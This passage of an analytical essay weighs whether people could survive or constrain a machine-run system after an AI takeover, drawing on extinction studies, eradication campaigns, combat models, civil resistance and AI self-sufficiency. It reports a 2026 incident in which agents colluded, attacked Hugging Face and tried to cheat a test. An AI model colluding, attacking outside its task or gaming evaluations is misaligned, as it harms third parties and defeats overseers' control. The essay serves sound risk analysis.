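The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that the study covers three known means, but an advanced AI might use one that the RAND team had never thought of.

One commenter on that reply answered that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the first step should be to name a strategy it could use. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that a theory which predicts nothing testable about today's systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They have an interest in the answer, because they run a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They were criticizing a theory about the motives of AI systems, but the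 complaint also applies to weapons, because nobody can estimate the chance of success of a method that nobody has described.

That is a good reply to the claim that extinction is likely, but it does not show that survivors are guaranteed. A guarantee would also have to cover methods that nobody has described. A careful study of human extinction in 1900 could not have included nuclear weapons, and one in 1925 would have had no good way to assess them. Unknown methods make the risk of extinction impossible to calculate, so nobody can show that it is zero.

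The Observatory's other objection, which doesn't depend on an unknown weapon, is that conquerors seldom kill everybody. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered with nearly all of its 9 million inhabitants still alive. The Observatory calculates that killing about 0.01 per cent of the population was enough to force the surrender. This leaves out the soldiers who died in the preceding days of fighting and the threat to bomb other cities, so it understates what the surrender took, but the deaths were still a tiny fraction of what extinction would require.

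The Observatory argues that once an AI had won control, it could kill the remaining people by any means and over any period. Isolation would then protect people less. An island community that can turn ships away for a year or two, until a pandemic burns out, can't keep doing so for three centuries. RAND asked how hard it would be to kill everyone starting from a world that people run, and the answer could be very different if an AI already ran it.

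A victorious system might also kill people without trying to. Its growing industry could make the planet unliveable, or, as Critch and Tsimerman (2025) suggest in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, it could gradually turn farmland over to machines. Vermeer says that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. That may well be right, but it does not rule out accidental extinction by a route that the team did not examine.

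Both objections are much stronger if an AI can win control. If it can't, it has neither unlimited time nor the freedom to do what it wants with the land, so the difficulty of killing dispersed people remains a serious obstacle.

### Rats on South Georgia

One common argument for survival is that an AI would have no reason to hunt down remote populations. According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, such people would pose no threat as long as they didn't start rebuilding civilisation. This is a reasonable argument for survival, but it depends on the survivors being harmless, so anyone who relies on it can't also claim that those survivors would threaten the AI.

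Cases where people were the stronger side help show when survivors constrain a stronger opponent. Rats and bacteria are both numerous, widespread and quick to exploit new conditions, but people have had very different results against the two.

Rats reached South Georgia, a mountainous British island in the South Atlantic, on sealing and whaling ships from the late eighteenth century. They spread along the coast and ate the eggs and chicks of seabirds that had evolved without ground predators. For about two centuries, nobody could do much about the rats. In three campaigns between 2011 and 2015, the South Georgia Heritage Trust, a small charity, dropped about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait from helicopters over roughly 1,000 square kilometres. The project cost about £10 million, or £10,000 per square kilometre. The trust declared the island free of rats in 2018, after teams with dogs and thousands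 of detection devices had found no sign of them.

The rats' adaptability did not save them. Rats are wary of unfamiliar food and learn to avoid what has made them ill, but this bait took days to work, so they had no chance to connect it with the illness and stop eating it in time.

Glaciers also helped the trust by dividing the rats' territory into separate blocks. The helicopters could clear one block without rats from the next moving back in, so the trust could deal with a dispersed population one block at a time.

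The last few animals are the hardest to eliminate in such a campaign. On Henderson Island in the Pacific, a similar operation in 2011 killed all but a few dozen of tens of thousands of rats. The survivors bred, the population recovered within a few years, and clearing the island would now take a whole new campaign. This is why the trust on South Georgia put bait everywhere that a rat might live and then spent so much effort searching for survivors, though it found none.

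### Bacteria in hospitals

Bacteria have done far better against people. Doctors began to use penicillin widely in the 1940s. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that about 14 per cent of the *Staphylococcus aureus* infections she tested in 1946 were resistant to it. By 1948 the figure was 59 per cent. The Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators estimated in *The Lancet* in 2022 that antibiotic resistance had directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

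Part of the difference is generation time. In good conditions, some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, so they can go through 72 generations in a day, which would take humans about 1,800 years. Rats need a few months per generation, so a resistant strain had little time to emerge on South Georgia before the bait killed them all.

But rats can evolve resistance. By about 1960, rats on some British farms had become resistant to warfarin, an older poison. Farmers had used it year after year without killing every rat, so the rats that tolerated it best survived and bred. On South Georgia, by contrast, each block of land got one thorough campaign. Repeated partial attacks lead a population to learn or evolve resistance, which cannot happen if the first attack leaves no survivors.

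Refuges also differ, and the most effective is one that the attacker wants to keep. On the island, the rats had nowhere to live that a helicopter couldn't reach. Bacteria live in soil, water, farm animals and hospital drains, and above all inside the people doctors are trying to save. A doctor can't use a treatment that kills every bacterium if it also kills the patient.

For the same reason, nobody tries to kill the last few per cent of the bacteria. In an ordinary infection, a drug only has to reduce their numbers until the patient's immune system can deal with the rest. Eradicating a common species worldwide would be extremely expensive even if it were possible, and many bacteria are useful to people. Hospitals instead manage the threat by isolating infected patients, screening new arrivals and holding back the newest antibiotics until others have failed.

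Bacteria therefore do constrain people, who run hospitals differently because of them. But people don't negotiate with bacteria, and would ignore them at once if a cheap, reliable cure for every infection came along. A constraint of this kind lasts only as long as removing its cause is harder than living with it.

Rats were a constraint on South Georgia until a charity spent £10 million removing them to protect the birds. They remain one in London and New York, mainly because the cities are full of food and shelter and nobody is willing to pay to remove them completely. Whether human survivors would constrain a machine-run system likewise depends on how much trouble they caused it and how many resources it would take to get rid of them.

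### Where people differ from rats and bacteria

People can't evolve defenses in time, but they can share what they learn, which is often faster than evolution. If one group discovers how to disable a type of drone, it can tell a thousand others the same day, much as bacteria pass resistance genes to one another. Survivors who have no radio, or who dare not use one, can't spread such discoveries as quickly.

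Unlike the rats on South Georgia, people can also understand what is happening to them. They could hide their fires, set traps, sabotage equipment, spread false information about where they were, or offer a deal. This difference is the biggest weakness of the comparison, and it favours people. It is also why a system might hunt people when it would leave other animals alone.

People also live on more than a hundred thousand times as much land as the trust cleared, and much of it adjoins land where other people live. Conservationists choose islands because animals from elsewhere cannot walk in. The success on South Georgia shows that a numerous, adaptable population can be wiped out under favourable conditions, but not how often an attacker would find such conditions on a continent.

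Other differences make people more vulnerable than rats. People are large, need a lot of food and usually leave visible signs such as fields, smoke and roofs, so they may be easier to find. They also breed very slowly. If 50 people survived and their numbers grew by 2 per cent a year, which would be fast for a group with no modern medicine, they would take about 350 years to reach 50,000. The rats on Henderson Island made a recovery of about that size in a few years. An attacker that missed a few dozen people would therefore have centuries to notice them before their numbers recovered.

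In the survival calculations, remoteness does the most to keep people alive, but it would also make them less of a constraint on a machine-run system. Bacteria affect how hospitals work because they live inside the buildings. People on a distant island would have to come within reach of the system to damage it, and it could then reach them.

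## Counting people against copies of an AI

There are about 8.2 billion people, and many of them live within walking distance of a power line or a warehouse. Those who think people's numbers would let them threaten or constrain a system run by machines tend to imagine them facing a limited number of machines.

### From one model to 300 million copies

Karnofsky challenged that view in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes an AI that can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, about as well as a person, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

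A developer trains a model once, at enormous cost, and can then run each copy cheaply. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. On those assumptions, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each.

That many copies would be more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, reserves included, but only 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money to pay for more computers, and to find ways to run more copies on each computer. He thought this could quickly produce billions of copies.

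The number of copies in the first batch understates how much work they could do. A full-time employee works perhaps 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and a copy can work all of them, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as 1.3 billion employees. The number of copies also depends on the length of the training run. If it had lasted only three months, the same computers could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

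The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs to run. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. But he set the computing power needed to run a copy at a tenth of her central estimate. With her central figure and the same training run, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million. He points out that using all of her central estimates would give a higher total, because her estimate of the computing power needed for training is also higher than his.

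These figures are dated. Karnofsky wrote before the release of ChatGPT and assumed that human-level AI would arrive in about 2036. Dario Amodei gives a more recent estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in how powerful people expect AI to be. He describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of instances of one model, each more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says that computing clusters are projected to be large enough to run millions of instances by about 2027.

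Amodei also asks his readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses, but he gives no calculation for that number. His speeds are loose as well. He has the AIs operating hundreds of times faster than people, yet taking only ten actions for each human one. At his range of 10 to 100 times human speed, 5 million instances would do as much thinking as 50 to 500 million people. Karnofsky's 300 million falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to include many other guesses.

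Speed and number are also not interchangeable. A hundred people can guard a hundred doors at once, but one very fast copy still has to wait for each door to open. Amodei accepts that the physical world could slow down the AI geniuses he describes. The copies also have no bodies, so both estimates count the equivalent of office workers, not soldiers.

Another difficulty is that most copies would be busy with other work. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that the outcome depends on how much AI labour there is and how much of it serves the AI systems' own goals instead of their users'. A copy that spends all day routing parcels adds nothing to an attack. Most people would not be fighting either, because they would be at work, looking after children or waiting to see what happened.

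### What a larger army is worth

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple way to weigh better fighters against more numerous ones. In his equations, a fighter's quality is the rate at which he puts enemies out of action, and the value of numbers depends on how the two sides fight.

If two armies fight hand to hand, one against one, the larger army can't use its extra men until someone at the front falls. Strength is then quality times number, which is Lanchester's linear law. With guns, everyone can shoot at anyone. Doubling an army then doubles its fire and halves the fire each of its soldiers receives, since the enemy has twice as many targets. Strength is therefore quality times number squared.

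The square law follows from two equations. Let A and B be the sizes of the armies, and a and b the quality of their fighters. Army A loses fighters at the rate bB, and army B loses them at the rate aA. So aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, army B will run out of fighters first.

Suppose one million machines face ten million people. Under the linear law, each machine has to be 10 times as effective as a person for the sides to be equal. Under the square law, it has to be 100 times as effective, because the people outnumber the machines 10 to 1 and the square of 10 is 100.

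But this assumes that all the people fight at once. Suppose instead that they fight as ten armies of one million, each starting after the last has lost. Each army then has a strength of one unit, so the ten add up to ten units, compared with a hundred if they had fought together. The machines would need to be only 10 times as effective to beat them all. Under the linear law, splitting up would make no difference. Dispersal helps some people survive, but in a battle with guns it could remove most of the advantage of having more people.

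The equations also leave out replacements. A soldier takes about eighteen years to raise, whereas a factory might build a drone, with its skills already installed, in an hour. People would then do better to attack the factories than the drones.

### Fighting an enemy that hides

People resisting a machine-run system would probably fight from hiding. In 1962 the American defence analyst Seymour Deitchman adapted Lanchester's equations to ambushes, in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*. In his model, guerrillas can see the soldiers they attack and aim at them, while the soldiers can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. The fewer guerrillas there are, the more of this fire misses.

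If 100 guerrillas fight 1,000 soldiers who shoot equally well in the open, then under the square law the soldiers kill all the guerrillas and lose about five of their own. If the guerrillas hide, they shoot no better than before, but more of the soldiers' shots miss. The two sides are evenly matched if hiding cuts each soldier's hit rate at the start of the fight to a fiftieth of what it would be in the open. If hiding cuts it further, the guerrillas win.

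Deitchman concluded that guerrillas could beat regular troops who were superior in both numbers and weapons. He thought the regular troops could also win by choosing suitable weapons, tactics and unit sizes, but that this would be extremely difficult without a large advantage in numbers.

In Deitchman's model, the side that is harder to find has the advantage, and that might not be the human side. Karnofsky imagines copies of an AI spread over many sites, some running secretly on computers that people think are doing something else. People looking for them would be in the position of Deitchman's soldiers. But a data centre uses as much electricity as a town and is hard to hide, and people may also struggle to hide in a city full of cameras.

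*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) extended this approach from single fights to whole revolts. In the model, both sides draw recruits and information from the population, and fight better in districts where people support them. The result depends on how many people support each side and how well each side fights in friendly and hostile districts, not on the sizes of the two forces at the start.

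If 10 per cent of people supported a machine-run system, for example, it would win outright only if it could subdue hostile districts more than nine times as effectively as the resistance could free them. Otherwise, it could at best reach a stalemate. Outnumbering the system's supporters therefore seems to help its opponents, since a system that most people opposed would need a large military advantage to win.

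However, the model assumes that both sides need the population, and a machine army might not. Atkinson and colleagues also consider a foreign power that intervenes from the air and suffers almost no losses. If its attacks on hostile districts are powerful enough, the side it helps wins even with very little popular support. Machines that need no recruits or local informants would resemble that air force more than either army in the original model, so the number of people opposed to them would matter much less.

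None of these models has a good record of prediction. Schaffer (1968), who developed similar equations for small guerrilla attacks, warned that they were "not adequate to predict the outcome of an insurgency". Atkinson and colleagues had no reliable data to test theirs. When they applied it to the war in Libya in June 2011, it suggested that a long stalemate was the most likely outcome under the conditions of the time. The rebels captured Tripoli two months later. The models are useful for showing why hiding and popular support matter, but not for predicting who would win.

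### How many guards for eight billion people

Keeping order after winning battles is a separate task. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), James Quinlivan of RAND compared the number of soldiers and police in past operations with the number of inhabitants rather than the number of rebels, because an occupier has to watch and protect everybody. Difficult cases such as Malaya and Northern Ireland had about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 people, compared with two or three police officers per 1,000 in an ordinary American city.

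Twenty guards per 1,000 people became a rule of thumb, and the US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual treated it as a common minimum. At that ratio, 8.2 billion people would require 164 million guards, about six times the number of people in all the world's armed forces. Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would be enough if each could do a guard's work, but they have no bodies and would need robots or human recruits.

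Jeffrey Friedman (2011), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, tested the rule on 171 campaigns since the First World War and found no support for a threshold at 20 per 1,000. Larger forces did somewhat better on average, but the effect varied a lot with the circumstances. Governments may also send more troops to wars that are going badly, which would make large forces look less effective than they are. The figure of 164 million is therefore a rough estimate of how much labour people have needed to control other people, not a minimum that a machine-run system would have to reach.

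Much of that labour is surveillance. In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. That is about 17 per 1,000, close to Quinlivan's figure, and many of them spent their time listening to conversations, opening letters and writing reports. AI could do most of this without hiring anyone. If, for illustration, it did nine-tenths of the guards' work, the number of guards needed worldwide would fall from 164 million to about 16 million. Someone or something would still have to make arrests in person.

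In Deitchman's terms, surveillance locates the guerrillas, so the other side can aim at them and benefit fully from its numbers again. But even very accurate surveillance makes many mistakes when it covers everyone. Suppose that one person in 10,000 actively resists, which is 820,000 people worldwide, and that software classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It would find nearly all the resisters, but would also flag about 82 million innocent people. For each real resister, the system would have about a hundred innocent people to investigate, release or punish.

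How much this would matter depends on how the innocent people reacted. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies since 1800 and found that states with more mechanised armies were less likely to win. They argue that soldiers who travel in vehicles meet fewer local people, learn less from them and so find it harder to tell rebels from bystanders. A system with cameras and microphones everywhere might not have this problem, because it would not depend on conversations with local people. It would still have to interpret what it saw, and people who knew they were being watched would try to mislead it.

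Quinlivan's calculation also assumes an occupier that wants to govern. A system that cared only about its power stations, factories and data centres could guard those and leave most people unpoliced. A system willing to kill people in large numbers would not need to keep order among them.

### People with tools

Under the square law, ten million people fighting together are far stronger than ten groups of a million fighting in turn. Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotent AI assumes that everyone suddenly agrees to resist, but some people would profit from the system and others would hope their neighbours took the risks. A system good at persuasion could widen these divisions.

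Grace nevertheless attributes human power to cooperation. Like Boyd and his colleagues, she credits shared knowledge more than individual intelligence, and she also credits trade and large-scale organisation. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can buy drinks from across the ocean. An AI as intelligent as one person would therefore gain very little from its intelligence alone.

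Her example of a large project is the building of the first atomic bombs, which took about 100,000 people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, joined them. The right comparison for a slightly superhuman AI is with the whole project, but people who expect it to invent a new weapon by itself are comparing it with a single scientist.

Grace infers that an AI's influence would depend partly on what society allowed it to do. People could refuse to let AI systems own property, keep their wages or hold certain jobs, and then the profits from the AIs' work would go to their human owners. This gives people an advantage over individual AIs, but only while people can enforce the rules. But Karnofsky's 300 million copies would themselves be a society, and Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing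 what humanity already knows.

She also argues that people will have AI too, so the fair comparison, even with large numbers of copies, is between AI agents and people with AI tools. She observed that an AI making art on its own initiative in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than a person using the art programs that already existed. She expects independent agents to keep an advantage in brief, fast tasks, where a person loses time operating the tool. That time would hardly matter in a large project such as scientific research.

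Turning to AIs for help works only if those AIs stay loyal. Karnofsky expects that most of them might be coordinating with the AIs people were fighting, in which case each one a person used would add to the other side's numbers. He likewise tells people who expect rival companies' AIs to keep each other in check that the AIs wouldn't do so if they preferred to cooperate against humans. He assumes that the copies would cooperate, though, and says little about how, except that they could email each other.

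### Seven hundred agents in July 2026

Some evidence on that assumption came from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two of the investigators work at METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

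Nobody had told the agents to cooperate. Many had received impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. Once the attack had begun, more than 90 per cent of the agents then using the shared message board joined it. In their reasoning, agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but that they expected it to help the group cheat on the test and were inclined to help their peers.

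The agents were also fairly well organised. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their work. Some risked their own success to run experiments whose results would be useful to the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time.

Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and some agents impersonated others. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. Something outside the group had probably shut them down. An organisation that people can stop by ending a few hundred processes is much weaker than you would expect from its numbers, at least while people control the computers.

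The incident supports Karnofsky's assumption that copies could organise themselves without human help. It is much weaker evidence that they would unite against humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, and most of them gave up little by helping each other. The 1,200 were at most about 6 per cent of the agents that OpenAI had launched. As far as anyone knows, the others didn't refuse to take part. Most of them may never have found the message board.

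The agents also all made the same mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they believed that the grader would check how they had got them, and they spent days trying to get around this check. As the investigators understand it, there was no such check, and the agents could have just handed in their answers. Groups of people make mistakes like this too, but a group with varied training and experience is more likely to include someone who doubts what the rest believe.

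Copies of one model have the same weights, so they have the same blind spots. The trick that beat KataGo at Go would have worked on every copy of that version. If a trick has a 1 per cent chance of fooling each of 1,000 human guards, and their weaknesses are independent, it will fool about ten of them. If the guards are 1,000 identical copies of an AI in identical conditions, a trick with the same chance will usually fool none, but one such trick in a hundred will fool all 1,000. An attacker who could try 100 different tricks would have a 63 per cent chance of finding one that worked on every copy.

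The same uniformity makes repairs faster, since a developer who finds a fix can apply it to every copy at once. Attackers would therefore gain the most by saving a shared weakness until they could exploit it everywhere on the same day, which again requires people to cooperate and keep a secret.

A machine-run system could also protect itself by using several different models, which could still cooperate. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the July activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an internal OpenAI model. But both came from the same company, so they may share more weaknesses than models from rival developers would.

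## How far a machine-run system depends on people

If a machine-run system needs work that only people can do, they can influence it by refusing to do that work. The system may then have to offer them something in return. People might also gain leverage from being able to attack the system or shut it down, but refusing to work takes no weapons and no access to the controls.

People whose work a system needs may still have little power over it. Suppose a port needs ten crane operators and a thousand people nearby can do the job. The ten can't demand much unless the other 990 also refuse the work. Their power also depends on who can hold out longer. If the port can manage without its cranes for six months and the operators have savings for six weeks, the port can outlast a strike.

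Strikes in different parts of a machine-run economy would take effect at very different speeds. A strike by power grid workers might shut down data centres within days, while a strike by workers who make computer chips would only stop the system's growth, because existing chips would keep working for years. During a strike, the workers might also depend on software that decides where food goes.

### Rulers who need obedience

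The best-known theory of this kind of leverage comes from the American political scientist Gene Sharp. His *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) argues that rulers have no power of their own and need people to accept their authority, work for them, contribute skills, obey out of habit, and supply money and materials. They also need the cooperation of police and soldiers to punish anyone who disobeys. The Satyagraha Foundation's *The Technique of Nonviolent Action* compares a ruler to a factory manager, whose production line stops when the workers leave their machines.

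In March 1920, for example, rebel troops seized Berlin and made a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, head of the German government. About 12 million workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days, although nobody had defeated his troops.

According to Sharp, disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to how many people disobey and how much the rulers depend on them. Activists usually concentrate on the number of people, because rulers have always depended on many. Automation could reduce that dependence. Sharp also thought that the more detailed a ruler's control, the more help it would require. That was true of the Stasi, but surveillance software could let rulers exert more detailed control without more help.

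Refusal also fails if the ruler can find someone else to carry out the order. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government arrested him and sent the troops under other officers. A ruler with a machine-run security force might not have to look for a replacement.

Sharp distinguishes four ways in which nonviolent struggle can succeed. The rulers may come to agree with the protesters, which is rare. More often, they make concessions without changing their minds, because they see no better option. They may also lose so much cooperation that they have to give in, or their organisation may collapse. Concessions would make people a limit on a machine-run system, but people would probably need one of the last two outcomes to regain control of it if it resisted.

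### A century of civil resistance

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent.

Their explanation is that more people will join a campaign if it doesn't require them to fight, and that soldiers and officials are more willing to change sides when nobody is trying to kill them. A government that attacks unarmed people may also lose supporters at home and abroad. All of this reduces the cooperation the government depends on.

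*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the comparison to 2019. The data cover 628 campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede, of which 565 had ended. Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak. About 51 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

These figures don't prove that nonviolence caused the difference, since people may choose it where they already have a better chance of success. Chenoweth says the advantage remains after accounting for the type of regime, its military strength and its use of repression. According to the *3.5% rule* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Alexei Anisin argues that the data set leaves out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions. He also says it overlooks violence without guns, such as throwing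 stones and burning cars, which helped some revolutions succeed. Chenoweth and a colleague have since revised the data to add cases and correct errors.

The best-known finding from this research is the 3.5 per cent rule, the claim that no government has withstood a movement that mobilised 3.5 per cent of the population at its peak. For the whole world, that would be about 287 million people. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, warns that the figure describes past movements and does not guarantee that future ones will win. Most successful movements never reached it, and a movement in Bahrain failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population took part.

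Bahrain's rulers depended unusually little on the people protesting against them. They had oil revenue, they recruited many of their police abroad, and in March 2011 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to help them. One case can't prove that this is why the movement failed, but Sharp's theory would predict that failure. A big crowd is dangerous to a government partly because it is likely to contain people the government needs, or their relatives. If a machine-run system needed neither the protesters nor their relatives, 287 million protesters might have little effect on it.

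Civil resistance has also become less successful. Chenoweth found that less than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with 65 per cent in the 1990s. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center says that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. The two figures probably cover different groups of movements, so they do not give a single failure rate, but both point to a decline.

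Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves than on the possibility that governments have learned how to divide them. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Movements also came to rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. This fits the idea that people's leverage comes from being needed, since a government can wait for a demonstration to end, but a general strike takes away the labour that keeps it running.

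These campaigns show that people can sometimes defeat much better-armed opponents. But the governments in all of them relied on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so none of the campaigns was against an opponent that could do without people.

### Drivers who switched off the app

Some companies already use software to manage large numbers of people, a practice known as *algorithmic management*. A ride-hailing app, for example, offers a driver a trip, sets the fare, tracks the journey and collects the passenger's rating. *Algorithms at Work* (2020), a research review by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, found that employers use such systems to direct, evaluate and discipline workers, and that workers resist in many ways.

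Some workers ignore the software's recommendations or feed it misleading data. Others organise online, go to court or persuade customers to give them better ratings. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, let clients reject work without paying for it. In response, workers used a website called Turkopticon to rate clients and warn each other about bad ones.

In May 2019 the local television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, were switching off their apps together for a minute or two before a flight's passengers came out. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised the fares, and the drivers then switched their apps back on. Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor allowed.

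The drivers only had to know that the pricing software responded to a shortage and that they could create one. But the trick would fail if enough other drivers stayed online, or if the company had 50 driverless cars waiting at the airport, because then there would be no shortage.

A courier who rejects a low-paying delivery uses the same kind of leverage. Bloomberg reported in 2021 on #DeclineNow, a Facebook group of about 40,000 couriers for the American company DoorDash. The group urged its members to reject any order that paid less than $7, in the hope that the software would raise its offers. The organisers cited their own rising earnings as proof that this worked, but the evidence is weak because demand for deliveries was also rising.

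The timing of a worker's refusal can matter as much as the refusal itself. In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (2022), Lindsey Cameron and Hatim Rahman compared workers at two large platform companies, one for car rides and one for freelance work. Workers had the most freedom to resist before they took on a job, and less at each later stage. A driver can easily turn down a trip, but once the passenger is in the car, a bad rating could reduce the driver's future work.

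These tactics let workers constrain the software, which offered higher fares than it otherwise would have. But the tactics gave them no control over the pricing rules, which the companies could later change. The workers also had a lot of help from outside the app, including courts, journalists and other jobs. People who depended on one machine-run system for both work and food would be in a much weaker position.

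### What it would take to run without people

People would lose the leverage their work gives them if AI became self-sufficient. Cotra proposed a strict test for this in a January 2026 essay. If every human suddenly died, the AI population, together with its chips, robots and industry, would have to be able to keep making copies of itself indefinitely.

The test covers what AI systems already have in place as well as their skills. An AI might have the skills to build a power station but no robots to build it with. If everyone died at that point, it might run out of power before it could make the robots. Cotra sees this as an advantage of the definition because she expects companies to put such abilities to use quickly once they exist.

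Electricity would be the most urgent problem. Backup generators at a data centre typically hold enough fuel for a day or two, after which the data centre needs the grid. Gas power stations need a constant supply of gas through pipelines, and most nuclear reactors need refuelling every 18 to 24 months. Solar panels can run for decades without fuel, but people or machines have to replace the electronics that connect them to the grid and repair power lines after storms.

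Parts in the data centres would also break down. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Software dealt with nearly all of them, and only three required significant manual work. An AI could therefore keep running for a while by working around broken parts, but it would eventually need new ones.

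To make new chips without people, a machine-run system would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon, slice the silicon into wafers and etch circuits on them. The most advanced etching requires machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes, and each contains more than 100,000 parts. The system would also have to make those parts, the machine tools that produce them, and the tools that produce the machine tools. A robot that could operate every machine in a chip factory would still be far from self-sufficient if it couldn't replace the machines.

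A machine-run system would need copper, steel, chemicals and fuel, which come from mines and refineries on several continents. Machines would have to extract these materials, load them onto ships and trucks, and keep the ports and roads usable. They would also have to build and repair the robots that did this work, including the repair robots.

Cotra's definition requires growth as well as survival. The AI population would have to find new materials when old ones ran out, cope with pollution from its own factories and protect itself against solar storms. Over centuries, it would need science and technology well beyond what people have now.

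A system could ignore a strike without passing Cotra's test. Suppose it had enough spare chips, fuel and robot parts to run for twenty years without growing. It would fail the test, but nobody could force it to negotiate by refusing to make chips for a year. Cotra thinks AI systems might even take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while they still needed people for important physical work. Self-sufficiency is much more relevant to extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before it could carry on without people would also destroy itself. This is why RAND included that ability among its four conditions.

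### Ten years or fifty

In her essay, Cotra says that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees, and the two compared their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published by Asterisk magazine. Lee gives such a population less than a 10 per cent chance of existing within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never exist.

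Part of their disagreement is about robots' hands. Lee thinks today's humanoid robots are nowhere near as good as people at handling objects. Dancing is fairly easy for them, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. The skin on the inside of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose work came up in the debate, argues that engineers don't have sensors that could record what human hands feel, so robots have no such data to learn from.

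But a robot might not need a humanlike hand. Self-driving cars use laser sensors to make up for what their cameras miss, and robots might similarly combine several kinds of touch sensor. Lee himself suggests that people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. Cotra thinks poor AI is probably a greater obstacle than poor bodies. If she is right, better AI could suddenly make existing robots much more useful, whereas Lee's view implies that engineers will have to improve motors, batteries and joints over many rounds of building and testing.

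The disagreement is also about *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. An AI that had read every textbook might have the same problem.

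Cotra answers that companies could train AI systems on that knowledge while the workers are still there, because it would be profitable. She also answers that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Whether trial and error is practical depends on how much damage the errors do, and a single mistake in a chip factory can ruin weeks of production.

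A new factory in Arizona owned by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC offers some evidence of how long tacit knowledge takes to acquire. In 2023 TSMC delayed production there by about a year, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. By late 2024 an executive reported that the share of usable chips in trial production was slightly higher than at similar factories in Taiwan. The lack of tacit knowledge was an obstacle, but it took years rather than decades to overcome. However, the Arizona workers had experts to teach them, whereas the AI in Lee's example would not.

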